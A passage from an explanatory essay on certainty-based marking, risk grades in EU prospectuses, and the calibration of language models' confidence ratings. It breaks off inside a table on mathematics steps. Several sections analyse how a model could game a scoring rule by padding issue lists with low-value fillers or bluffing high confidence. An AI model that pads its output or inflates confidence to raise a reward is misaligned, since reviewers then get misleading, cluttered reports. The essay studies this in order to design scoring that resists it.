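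Another complaint is that ratings make exams complicated and stressful. Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj (2022), in *The Reliability and Medical Students’ Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking*, tried UCL's marking scheme on 89 medical students in Ljubljana, only one of whom had come across it before. The students took a 20-question revision test that didn't count. 78% called the scheme fair and 94% useful, but 40 of the 89 did not complete the questionnaires given before and after the test. Many wanted more practice before a graded exam with the scheme. The average score barely changed (80.4% with the certainty bonus and 79.8% without), although many students' ranks did.

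The "reliability" in that study's title means something different from Gardner-Medwin's. The researchers compared students who said they learned best by seeing, hearing, reading or doing, and found no significant difference in their scores. They didn't randomly assign students to different marking schemes, so the study provides little evidence about whether scoring the ratings changed how anyone answered. Practice with ratings may not teach students much. Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues (2019), in *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation*, found that certainty-based marking made students like a course more but did not raise their final exam scores.

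Ratings could also disadvantage groups that tend to be modest, but the evidence doesn't point to a consistent bias against either sex. In Gardner-Medwin's practice sessions, men chose level 3 for 58% of questions and women for 31%. The men also got more answers right overall (71% against 64%), and at level 3 men and women were right about equally often (82% and 85%). A later study of 842 medical students, *Knowledge self-monitoring, efficiency, and determinants of self-confidence statement in multiple choice questions*, found only small differences between the sexes in 106,806 rated answers. In Karlsson and Lunander's test, women overestimated themselves more than men at high confidence, perhaps because they scored lower overall.

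### Risk factors in European prospectuses

A company offering shares or bonds to the public usually has to publish a prospectus that includes a list of risks. Article 16 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1129* (2017) limits the list to risks that are specific to the company or its securities and material to an investor's decision. The company must assess each risk by its probability and the expected size of the harm, much as American courts do for uncertain events. It may publish the result as a grade of low, medium or high.

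The EU amended the article in 2024 through Regulation 2024/2809. The grade is still optional, but the article now bans risk factors that are generic or serve only as disclaimers. Companies must also list the most material risks in each category in a way that matches their assessment.

National regulators check a prospectus before approving it. *Guidelines On Risk factors under the Prospectus Regulation* (2019), published by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) before the amendment, describes how they should review the list of risks. If the text doesn't make clear why a risk is material, the regulator should challenge it and can ask for changes. The regulator does not have to judge materiality itself, because that remains the company's job, and nobody compares the company's ratings with an answer key.

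Several of ESMA's instructions address ways of gaming a list that also concern graders of legal memos. Each risk should appear only once. Companies should not copy irrelevant risks from other prospectuses, and regulators should normally question a list with more than ten categories and subcategories. ESMA also objects to excessive "mitigating language", such as a long account of how well the company manages a risk, which can leave readers unsure whether any material risk remains. If good management has made the risk immaterial, the company should delete either the risk or the reassurance.

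EuropeanIssuers, an association representing listed companies, objected to parts of the draft in its *Response to ESMA Consultation on Guidelines on Risk Factors* (2018). It argued that materiality is very hard to assess and may be subjective, since risks differ in probability, timing and effect. For example, a cyberattack could interrupt business, damage property and lead to lawsuits, and each of these could be huge but nearly impossible to quantify. The association opposed any ranking of the risks. It also pointed out that a risk shared by many companies can still be real. Young biotechnology companies, for example, usually spend cash without earning revenue, and investors should know that. A ban on generic entries could remove such a risk from the list, whereas a rating would keep it and show how much it matters.

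Difficulty alone is a weak reason not to give a rating. Students also find it hard to state probabilities, but most do it reasonably well after practice. However, students learn within minutes or weeks whether they were right, while a company may wait years to find out whether a risk occurs and may publish only a few prospectuses in that time.

Legal liability is probably a greater obstacle. EuropeanIssuers warned that companies may not want to be liable for an estimate, and ESMA cautioned against risk factors that only shield their authors from liability. Suppose that omitting a risk that later occurs would cost a company €10 million in claims, and that adding a paragraph about it costs €1,000. The company would then save money, on average, by including every risk with a chance above 1 in 10,000. These numbers are invented, but any large penalty for omissions has the same effect as coverage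 grading when additions cost little.

The optional grade does not change this. A company that grades a risk as low may face awkward questions if the risk occurs, and one that grades it as high may put off buyers, so leaving the grade out is safer. But liability may not be the only cause of long lists. EuropeanIssuers also blamed regulators who ask for additions, and lawyers who follow investors' requests and international practice.

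ESMA's guidelines and the companies' response date from before the guidelines took effect in December 2019, so they record each side's expectations and cannot show whether the lists became shorter or more specific. In 2024 lawmakers wrote a ban on generic risks into the regulation itself, which suggests that they still saw a problem but is weak evidence about the lists.

### Adapting exam marks to an issue list

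UCL's marking scheme would need changes before it could be used to score a list of issues. At level 1, a right answer earns a mark and a wrong one loses nothing. That is harmless in an exam, because students can't add questions, but the writer of a memo could add extra issues at level 1 with a chance of gaining marks and no risk of losing any.

A grader can fix this by deducting a little when an issue graded low is not in the answer key. For example, an issue in the key could earn 1, 2 or 3 points when the model grades it low, medium or high, and an issue outside the key could lose 0.1, 0.6 or 2.6 points. If an issue has probability q of being in the key, the expected scores are 1.1q − 0.1, 2.6q − 0.6 and 5.6q − 2.6. The model then maximizes its expected score by omitting an issue when q is below 9 percent, grading it low up to 33 percent, medium up to 67 percent and high above that. The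 table applies both sets of marks to the dismissal memo and twenty fillers that each have a 2 percent chance of being in the key.

| Issue | True probability | UCL marks: best level and expected score | Adapted marks: best grade and expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | 0.9 | 3, earning 2.10 | high, earning 2.44 |
| Overtime pay | 0.7 | 2, earning 0.80 | high, earning 1.32 |
| Handbook procedure | 0.4 | 1, earning 0.40 | medium, earning 0.44 |
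| Non-compete clause | 0.1 | 1, earning 0.10 | low, earning 0.01 |
| Defamation | 0.1 | 1, earning 0.10 | low, earning 0.01 |
| E-mail privacy | 0.05 | 1, earning 0.05 | omit |
| Twenty fillers | 0.02 each | 1, earning 0.40 in total | omit |

Under UCL's marks, the fillers together earn as much as the handbook issue, as they did under coverage grading. Under the adapted marks, they would together lose about 1.6 points, so the model should leave them out, while the non-compete clause stays in the memo with a low grade. The lawyer gets three grades she can read at a glance, and each one corresponds to a definite range of probabilities, unlike the grades in a prospectus.

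The adapted marks are somewhat less precise, since an issue at 0.7 and one at 0.9 both get a high grade. Padding a list with worthless entries also raises the score again, on average, if graders accept more than about 9 percent of them.

Moodle recommends certainty ratings only for questions with a single response, because a student may be sure of one part of an answer and unsure of another. The same reasoning supports rating each issue in a memo separately instead of giving the whole list one confidence figure. Moodle also warns teachers never to mark an arguably correct answer as wrong. Students who lose six marks on a disputed answer will complain, and the teacher can then correct the answer key. A developer training a model gets no such complaints and has to look for errors in the key, perhaps starting with the issues that the model rated high and the grader rejected.

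## How informative models' ratings of their own findings are today

A language model asked to rate the issues in a memo will give every issue a number, though it has usually had no practice at this. If the ratings are well calibrated, about 70% of the issues rated 0.7 are real, and a lawyer can rely on the numbers themselves. If real issues only tend to get higher ratings than false ones, she can still use the ratings to sort the list. In studies from 2026, strong models often rank their answers well, but their ratings tend to be too high on hard or unfamiliar tasks, and some models raise many false alarms when there is nothing to find.

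### Flawed and clean backtests

A backtest runs a trading strategy on past market data to see what it would have earned. A small mistake, such as using tomorrow's price to decide what to buy today, can make a bad strategy look good. Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) built 48 pairs of backtests for *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* In each pair, one backtest contains a planted flaw and the other is a clean control that differs in only one detail of method. Without the controls, a model that flagged every backtest as flawed would appear to do very well.

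When the main model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, reviewed program code without a list of possible flaws, it found 35 of the 48 flaws but also flagged 45 of the 48 clean backtests, so a human reviewer would have to deal with 45 needless review threads. In one pair of flawed and clean versions, the model correctly reported, with a confidence of 1.00, that the flawed strategy traded on future returns. It also wrongly reported, with a confidence of 0.85, that the clean version leaked future data, and cited the lines that a careful programmer adds to prevent such leaks.

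Filtering by confidence would not have solved the problem. The 281 judgments with the highest stated confidence were all above 0.85 and averaged 0.94. Among those that concerned clean rather than flawed backtests, 35% were false alarms.

The quadratic score penalizes such overconfidence heavily. Suppose the model had rated all 80 of its flags on the code at 0.94. The 35 real ones would earn 34.9 points and the 45 false ones would lose 39.8, totaling −4.9. Rating every flag at 0.44, the share that were real, would earn 15.3 points.

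Better instructions removed most of the false alarms. The table shows DeepSeek V4 Flash's results on code and on prose descriptions of the same backtests.

| Instructions | Flaws found in code | Clean code flagged | Flaws found in prose | Clean prose flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list of flaws | 35 of 48 | 45 of 48 | 39 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| List of eight flaws | 48 of 48 | 10 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
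| List, plus a warning that clean items are common | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

Asking a model to look for flaws probably suggests that some exist, and the warning corrects that impression. For a legal memo, the equivalent would be telling the model that courts usually decide about three issues in a case of this kind, as they did in Xie and colleagues' judgments.

The warning worked better for some models than for others. GPT-4o mini, a small older model, found all 48 flaws in the code but still flagged 38 of the 48 clean items. GPT-4.1 mini also found every flaw and flagged 8 clean items, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite flagged no clean items but missed 6 flaws. DeepSeek and the two GPT models would have tied if only the flaws they found had counted. The backtests were synthetic and no human reviewers were tested, so it is unclear how many false alarms a professional would raise.

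Ulesov and colleagues also varied the role that the prompt assigned to DeepSeek, keeping the warning in place. As an "auditor" it flagged no clean code, as a "quant reviewer" 1 item, as a "skeptical reviewer" 5 and as a "risk manager" 6. Its average confidence in these roles was 0.953, 0.952, 0.928 and 0.911. The paper concludes that a confidence filter would discard the flags of the better-calibrated roles first, but its own figures suggest the opposite. The two roles that raised most of the false alarms stated lower confidence, so a strict filter should remove more of *their* flags. A filter at 0.8 might hardly distinguish the roles at all, since all four averages are well above it. (The averages also seem to cover every judgment a role made, including correct decisions to pass a clean backtest, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen to the flags.)

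### False alarms in papers and software

Frontier models did better in a test on scientific papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) had twelve AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, review 30 recent preprints in astrophysics and machine learning, both with planted errors and without. On the clean copies, most systems had a false-positive rate below 10%, and claims about mathematics were the main source of false alarms.

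That rate is not comparable with the 45 out of 48 in the backtests, because it is a share of the claims a reviewer made, not of the clean items it reviewed. If one of a review's ten claims is false, the rate is only 10%, but the author still goes looking for an error that doesn't exist. The researchers also counted only clear claims of error, so tentative remarks did not affect the rate, however many a reviewer made.

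Results from software security are less favorable. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) asked models whether single functions contained a vulnerability. Every frontier model it tested had a false-positive rate between 15% and 46%. Claude Opus 4.7 called 64.7% of all the samples vulnerable, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 68.7%. The paper argues for specialized models, the best of which had a false-positive rate of 9.7%.

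### Confidence in separate claims

Rating each claim in a long factual answer is similar to rating each entry in an issue list. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash for five claims about each of 20 people and its confidence in each claim. Wikipedia supported 83 of the 100 claims, contradicted 5 and did not settle the other 12. The model's average confidence was 0.92 for the supported claims and 0.83 for the contradicted ones. The ranking was useful, since the supported claim had the higher confidence in about 88% of possible pairings of a supported claim with a contradicted one. But the model's confidence in the false claims was much too high, and under the quadratic score a false claim at 0.83 loses 0.69 points. With only five false claims, these estimates are imprecise.

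The ranking was better still on short trivia questions, where both DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one in about 95% of pairings. But when Meyer and colleagues reworded the request without changing its meaning, between 4% and 9% of the ratings for the same answers crossed a cut-off of 0.8.

A developer could instead count how often each issue appears across several memos, which requires no stated confidence, but this method worked less well in the trivia test. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three additional answers. Similarly, a model that wrongly treats an issue as important will probably list it in every memo.

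*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) compared calibration on ordinary trivia with calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. It used expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. The stated confidence of DeepSeek-R1, an older reasoning model, had an ECE of 0.067 on trivia and 0.325 on TruthfulQA. The paper's own method, which scores claims separately, had an ECE of 0.006 on trivia and 0.412 on TruthfulQA for GPT-4o. That difference may not be due to the questions alone, because the trivia scores came from agreement between repeated answers and the TruthfulQA scores came from the model's checks of its own claims.

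Even on trivia, DeepSeek-R1's confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its average confidence was close to its actual accuracy, but its ratings would have been little help in sorting a list.

### Confidence in generated code

Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, had three models write 36,000 pieces of Python code for 100 security-sensitive tasks. After writing each piece, the model stated the probability that it was secure. GPT-4o-mini's code was secure about 14% of the time, and its stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.377. Stating 0.14 every time would have given a better score of 0.12. If each claim that the code was secure had been an entry on a list, it would have lost 0.24 points on average under the quadratic score. Gemini-2.0-Flash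 and Qwen3-Coder-Next were overconfident too.

Part of this overconfidence comes from a mismatch between the question and the grading. The prompt told the model to assume the code passed its ordinary tests and asked whether it was secure, but the graders counted code as secure only if it passed those tests and resisted the attacks. A model could therefore answer the question accurately and still look overconfident. Calibration improved when the researchers removed code that failed the ordinary tests. A lawyer would create the same mismatch by asking how likely an issue is "if the facts are proved" and then using an answer key that depends on whether they were.

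The models did far worse when they had to repair vulnerabilities in whole software projects. GPT-4o-mini gave insecure code a rating of 0.8 or higher in 83.2% of cases, compared with 16.9% for the single-file tasks. The paper's main results put the single-file figure at 33.9%, but the increase is large either way. The other two models' rates on whole projects were 70.1% and 73.9%. A real client's file resembles a software project more than a short exercise, because the relevant facts are scattered over many documents.

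### A frontier model on medical questions

Some of the best results for a current frontier model come from rheumatology. In October 2026, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol 172 questions from Spanish specialty-training exams and asked for a probability for each option (*Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*). The model gave 170 of its answers a probability of 0.90 or more, and all 170 were correct. One of the other two was wrong.

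GPT-6 Sol made so few errors on the exam that the results barely test its stated confidence. The questions are also public, so the model may have seen them in training. Its results on 52 harder diagnostic cases are more informative. It chose the right diagnosis in 40 of them. It was right in all 23 cases where it stated a confidence of 0.90 or more, so all 12 mistakes were among the other 29. With only 23 cases, its true accuracy at 0.90 or above could still be as low as about 86%.

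The calibration of Jev 1.13, another model in the study, varied considerably within one specialty. Jev belongs to a new class of models that choose among fixed options and return a probability for each without writing text. On the exam, 98.5% of its answers at 0.90 or above were correct. On the diagnostic cases, 11 of 13 such answers were correct, and its average confidence was 0.66 although it was right only half the time.

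The researchers also tried 18 cases in which none of the listed diagnoses was correct. Six of the nine model setups still gave at least one wrong diagnosis a probability of 0.90 or more. When the researchers added "None of the above" as an option, GPT-6 Sol never chose it in these cases. Probabilities divided among fixed options describe how the options compare with each other, so the best of several wrong diagnoses can look very likely. Rating each issue in a memo separately avoids this, because the ratings don't have to add up to 1.

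### Why calibration may not carry over

One reason is that a flag is less likely to be correct where real problems are rare. With the list of eight flaws, DeepSeek V4 Flash raised 48 correct flags and 10 false ones on the backtest code, so a flag had a 0.83 probability of being correct. Half of those backtests were flawed. If only one in ten were, 100 backtests would produce 10 correct flags and about 19 false ones, and the probability would fall to 0.35. A model can't adjust its stated probabilities for this unless it knows how common flaws are.

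*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) makes a similar calculation for models that accept or reject short functions. If one function in ten were defective, about 35% of the functions rejected under one of the paper's prompts would be correct. With a different set of labels for the same functions, the figure would be 59%.

In law, models can also be confidently wrong because rules change. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested chatbots on Indian contract law and counted wrong verdicts given with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10. The rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Meta AI often applied rules that had since been amended, yet its confidence averaged 9.1. A model may be as familiar with an outdated rule as with the current one, so its confidence would not reveal the error. The study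 measured confidence in verdicts, not in lists of issues, but it is the closest legal measurement available.

A developer can try to correct poor calibration by fitting a curve to past answers, which might turn every stated 0.9 into a 0.7. The usual curves change the numbers but keep their order, so they can't improve a poor ranking. The corrections also don't always work on new material. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tested Llama and Qwen models on two sets of mathematics problems. Corrections fitted on the easier set improved calibration on the harder one, but corrections fitted on the harder set generally worsened calibration on the easier one.

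*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to predict confidence from models' internal activity. The learned predictors carried over between similar datasets but not reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that the standard correction to confidence scores works for most code generation but fails for repairing bugs. They suspect that averaging the score over the whole program hides doubt about the few edits that matter.

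Some of the evidence is positive. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), a correction fitted on any one of three datasets also improved calibration on the other two. But uncorrected numbers are easy to improve on, and a developer who wants ratings for employment disputes should still check them on employment disputes, with about as many irrelevant issues as real files contain.

### Tools that use a cut-off

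Some tools already use confidence to keep lists short. Anthropic's *Code Review*, a plugin with more than 438,000 installs, uses five AI reviewers to check a proposed change to a program. It rates each finding from 0 to 100 and posts those at 80 or above, unless the user changes the cut-off. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that approves low-risk changes without a human reviewer, but only if the model's confidence that a change is safe meets a fixed threshold of 8 out of 10.

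Anthropic's plugin page calls its scale a confidence scale, but the plugin's instructions, in a copy titled *Code Review Plugin*, mix likelihood with importance. They define 50 as "real but minor", 75 as "real and important" and 100 as "definitely real". A minor bug that certainly exists would therefore get about 50, and the programmer would never see it, because even 75 is below the cut-off. A serious bug with an even chance of being real might also get 50, so a grader couldn't apply a proper scoring rule to these numbers.

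Anthropic also offers a managed service with the same name that separates whether a finding is real from how much it matters. A verification step first checks each candidate against how the code behaves, and the service then labels the remaining findings "Important", "Nit" (minor) or "Pre-existing" (a bug that was already there) (Anthropic, *Code Review*). Programmers can vote each finding up or down, and Anthropic uses the votes to tune the reviewer. If the service stated a probability for each finding, these votes could serve as the outcomes for scoring it. Programmers who run reviews locally can choose an effort level, and the lowest level reports only the findings in which the model is most confident.

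Labels of importance need testing too. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), AI reviewers read papers with five planted wrong numbers. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of those numbers, but the overall scores barely fell. The paper takes this to mean that the reviewers noticed the errors but gave them too little weight. But some may have repeated a number in their summary without noticing it was wrong.

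*ContraVis* (2026) presents a contract-review tool that shows lawyers possible contradictions, each with a confidence from 0 to 100. The experts who tried it accepted or rejected each contradiction by comparing the clauses themselves, and the paper leaves better calibration of their trust to future work.

The share of a reviewer's comments that are useful isn't enough to judge it by, because a list with few false alarms may still miss most of what matters. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested code reviewers on 174 changes, each with one known defect. Of the comments made by Google's Gemini Code Assist, 78% were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the defects. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third. The study did not test a confidence cut-off, so it can't show whether one caused Gemini's low detection rate.

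With a fixed cut-off, the lawyer can't choose where to stop reading. At a cut-off of 0.8, with honest ratings, the dismissal memo would list only retaliation, and she would never see the overtime claim at 0.7. The cut-off also makes small differences in ratings matter too much. If an issue's true probability is 0.80, a change of wording that moves its rating from 0.78 to 0.83 determines whether the reader sees it, but changes the expected quadratic score by only 0.0005.

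The larger difference is that a filter alone gives a model no incentive to rate honestly. A model rewarded for every real issue that gets through would do best by rating everything above 80. Adding Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers would prevent this, but like any score with a single threshold, it would not reward precise ratings above the cut-off.

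## Experiments that train language models on scored confidence

Developers can also use a scoring rule as the reward in training. In reinforcement learning, the model answers the same question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so expressing doubt doesn't raise the reward. A calibration reward also scores the model's stated confidence, usually by subtracting the Brier score of that confidence from the score for the answer.

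### One answer with one confidence

Damani and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotPotQA, whose factual questions require combining information from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without the facts it needed. They then tested it on HotPotQA and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

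| Training | HotPotQA accuracy | HotPotQA Brier score | HotPotQA ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model rating the answers | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

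The calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotPotQA and lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. On the other tasks it roughly halved the error, while training on correctness alone made calibration worse than before training. Still, an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is too large for a lawyer to take the stated confidence at face value.

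After training on correctness alone, the model seems to have stated near certainty for every answer. It was right 63% of the time on HotPotQA, so a confidence of 1 on every answer would give a Brier score and an ECE of 0.37, and the researchers measured 0.37 for both. Its confidence was also no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones, doing so in 50% of pairings.

Much of the improvement from the calibration reward probably came from lowering confidence on all answers. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 0.62 would have a Brier score of about 0.24, compared with the trained model's 0.21. The trained model did learn to distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent, giving the right answer higher confidence in 69% of pairings. That would help a lawyer sort a list of issues, but many weak issues would still rank above strong ones.

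The second rating model did nearly as well on ECE, but on the other tasks it ranked right answers above wrong ones in 58% of pairings, compared with 68% for the model trained on both goals. Using it also means running two models.

In a separate experiment on 15,000 mathematics problems, the calibration reward reduced ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10. Damani and colleagues also tried first training the model to imitate 500 examples of written reasoning about uncertainty. This improved calibration further, but accuracy on unrelated tasks dropped sharply, possibly because the training overwrote some of what the model had learned earlier.

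Some later work keeps the single final answer but changes other parts of the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds the confidence a model states during its reasoning to a Brier-based reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tells two small models, Qwen 3 (4B) and Gemma 4 (E2B), in the prompt that they earn points for being right and for being well calibrated.

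### Three diagnoses, each with a confidence

Puri and colleagues ran the training experiment most like a rated issue list. They trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 cases from DDXPlus, a medical dataset in which several diagnoses may fit the same patient. The model read the patient's symptoms and history, then had to give three different diagnoses with a confidence for each. A program counted a diagnosis as correct only if its wording exactly matched an accepted one, and a set that repeated a diagnosis received no reward.

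In one case, a 61-year-old man has chest pain and is coughing up blood. The trained model listed pulmonary embolism at 0.45, pneumonia at 0.35 and tuberculosis at 0.20. The answer key lists nine accepted diagnoses, including pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism, so only the model's top choice counted as wrong. Under the quadratic score, this list would earn 0.74.

The researchers trained a second version that earned points only for correct answers, to isolate the effect of the Brier penalty. They repeated the comparison on HotPotQA, where only one answer is right, and on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, where the model wrote three different programs for each task.

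| Task | Brier penalty in training | Coverage | Set-level ECE | ECE over all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | no | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| DDXPlus | yes | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| HotPotQA | no | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| HotPotQA | yes | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| MBPP | no | 1.35 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| MBPP | yes | 1.38 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

Coverage here measures how many of the three answers are right. Set-level ECE measures the calibration of the probability that at least one is right. For DDXPlus, Puri and colleagues calculated that probability from the three confidences as if the diagnoses were independent, then compared it with how often a set contained a correct diagnosis.

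The DDXPlus results are encouraging because the penalty greatly improved calibration and hardly changed coverage. A lawyer reading a memo needs to know whether each issue is worth her time, so the last column matters more to her than the set-level figure. The improvement in that column was smaller, from 0.10 to 0.04.

The Brier score over all answers improved only from 0.19 to 0.18, which suggests that the ratings became more accurate on average without getting much better at separating right diagnoses from wrong ones. Rating every diagnosis at the average rate of correct diagnoses would have produced a Brier score of 0.18 or 0.19, whether coverage means the number of correct answers per set, as the results table describes it, or the share, as in the paper's formula.

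Asking for a list also lowered the accuracy of the first diagnosis on DDXPlus to 43%, compared with 55% when the researchers trained a model with the calibration reward to give a single diagnosis. A lawyer with time for only one issue might therefore prefer a model trained to name one. On MBPP, asking for a list raised the accuracy of the first program from 27% to 48%.

The MBPP results also show how easily a list can repeat the same answer. Puri and colleagues counted programs as different if their code had a different structure. In one example, the task is to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of the model's three programs convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths. They differ only in which intermediate results they store, but both would earn credit, like two wordings of the retaliation claim in a memo.

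### Confidences that add up to one

On HotPotQA, the penalty barely improved calibration. The first answer's ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer. Puri and colleagues attributed this to the model's tendency to make its three confidences add up to 1. One of the three answers was right in only 27% of cases, so a calibrated total would usually have been far below 1. If the model was overconfident throughout, the set-level ECE of 0.44 suggests that the total averaged about 0.71.

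The reward favors lower totals, but training can only reinforce attempts the model makes. If every attempt at a question has a total close to 1, there is no much lower total to reinforce. The researchers thought the model might learn to give lower totals through trial and error, but it did not. On HotPotQA, they also gave no format reward when the total exceeded 1, which discourages such totals but not those between 0.27 and 1.

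The habit may affect DDXPlus too. Several diagnoses can be correct at once, yet the confidences in the example above add up to exactly 1, as do those in the paper's other DDXPlus example (0.40, 0.30 and 0.30). Two examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that asking a model to rate each entry separately is not enough to make it do so.

In the dismissal memo, the true probabilities add up to 2.25. If the model scaled its ratings down to add up to 1, retaliation would fall from 0.9 to 0.40 and overtime from 0.7 to 0.31. The order would stay the same, but the expected quadratic score would fall from 1.48 to 1.02, and a lawyer who investigates only issues rated 0.5 or higher would investigate none. Each additional issue would lower the other ratings further.

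When only one answer can be right, confidences should add up to 1, as long as the model can put some probability on answers it hasn't listed. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) asked models to list every answer they considered possible, plus "None of the above" for open-ended questions, and to give confidences that total 1. In training, any other total received a reward of −1. Otherwise, they used Damani and colleagues' reward, treating the candidate with the highest confidence as the model's answer.

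Researchers trained Qwen3-4B in three ways and tested it on open-ended questions from HotPotQA and clinical case reports. Its expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) was 0.254 when it gave one answer with a confidence, 0.153 when it gave two answers, and 0.093 when it gave a full set of candidates. Accuracy was about 34% each time. Including "None of the above" in the prompt seems to matter a great deal for small models. Without any training, removing that option raised Qwen3-4B's ECE on the open-ended questions from 0.331 to 0.501. For GPT-4.1, a larger model, ECE rose only from 0.100 to 0.126.

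The method has limits even for single answers. On olympiad mathematics problems, asking the untrained Qwen3-4B for a full set of candidate answers lowered its accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0%, perhaps because it is hard to think of several plausible answers. Training raised accuracy to 74.0%.

Wang and colleagues let the model choose how many candidate answers to list, but their results don't show how a model would list issues if it could choose the number. They count only the top candidate as the answer, so a model can't earn extra points by adding candidates. Their rule that confidences must total 1 also doesn't suit a memo, where retaliation and unpaid overtime may both be in the answer key. Even if the model rates each issue separately, someone has to check that the ratings don't tend toward a fixed total.

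### What would happen if the list length were free

Puri and colleagues also trained models to give two, three, four or five diagnoses without confidences, and the longer sets contained more correct ones. In every run, however, the researchers chose the length. Their reward would not be safe if the model chose it, because the reward adds up the hits but averages the Brier penalties. They did not examine this case, so the calculation here is an extension of their work. For a list of K issues, the reward is

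(number of hits) − (sum of Brier penalties) / K.

The table applies it to the dismissal memo. Ratings are honest except in the fourth row.

| List | Expected hits | Average Brier penalty | Expected reward | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation only | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Best three | 2.00 | 0.18 | 1.82 | 1.46 |
| All six | 2.25 | 0.13 | 2.12 | 1.48 |
| All six, each rated 0.9 | 2.25 | 0.51 | 1.74 | −0.81 |
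| All six plus twenty fillers at 0.02 | 2.65 | 0.04 | 2.61 | 1.49 |
| All six plus fifty non-issues at 0 | 2.25 | 0.01 | 2.24 | 1.48 |

The twenty fillers raise the expected reward by 0.48, compared with 0.008 under the quadratic score. This is more than the 0.40 they would add under plain coverage grading, because fillers are easy to predict and so lower the average penalty. For the same reason, adding fifty points that are certainly irrelevant raises the reward by 0.11.

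Adding an issue always increases the expected reward, however weak the issue is, so the model has an incentive to keep adding them. An issue with true probability q adds q to the expected number of hits. If the list now has K issues, the average penalty rises by at most q(1 − q)/K, which is less than q.

Averaging also reduces the penalty for bluffing as the list grows. Rating the non-compete clause at 0.9 instead of 0.1 loses 0.64 points under the quadratic score, but only 0.11 points when averaged over a list of six and 0.02 over a list of 26. A memo that rated all six issues at 0.9 would still score 1.74, more than twice as much as an honest memo that lists only retaliation.

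Dividing by 3 at every length would not solve the problem. Each honestly rated issue would then earn q − q(1 − q)/3 on average, which for a filler at 0.02 is 0.013 points, about 34 times what it earns under the quadratic score. The trouble is that a hit is now worth three times as much as the largest Brier penalty. In general, if a hit is worth λ points and the full Brier penalty applies, an honest issue earns

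λq − q(1 − q) = (λ − 1)q + q².

The first term is ordinary coverage grading, and it disappears only when λ is 1. Damani and colleagues' condition rules out awarding less than one point per hit, and awarding more than one rewards the model for padding its list. A developer adapting Puri and colleagues' method to lists of any length should therefore add up the Brier penalties instead of averaging them, and deduct a small amount for the effort of reading each entry.

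### Separate claims within one solution

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems and let it decide how many claims to rate. The model divided each solution into steps and gave each step a confidence and a short explanation of any doubt. The training data had no labels for whether individual steps were right, so the researchers combined the step confidences into one number and applied the quadratic score to that number and the correctness of the final answer.

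They compared two ways of combining the step ratings, multiplying them and taking the minimum. Multiplying makes sense if errors in different steps are independent and the answer is right only when every step is. But errors tend to occur together, and a product can hide overconfidence. Ten steps rated 0.8 give a product of 0.11, which looks suitably cautious for a wrong solution even though each rating is high. To express the same doubt with the minimum, the model must rate at least one step at 0.11, which encourages it to look for the weakest step.

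The table shows the results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. GPT-5 judged whether each step was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, had no special training for this test.

| Model | Steps judged correct | Right step rated above wrong one | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 55.8% | 61.7% of pairings | 0.456 | 0.419 |
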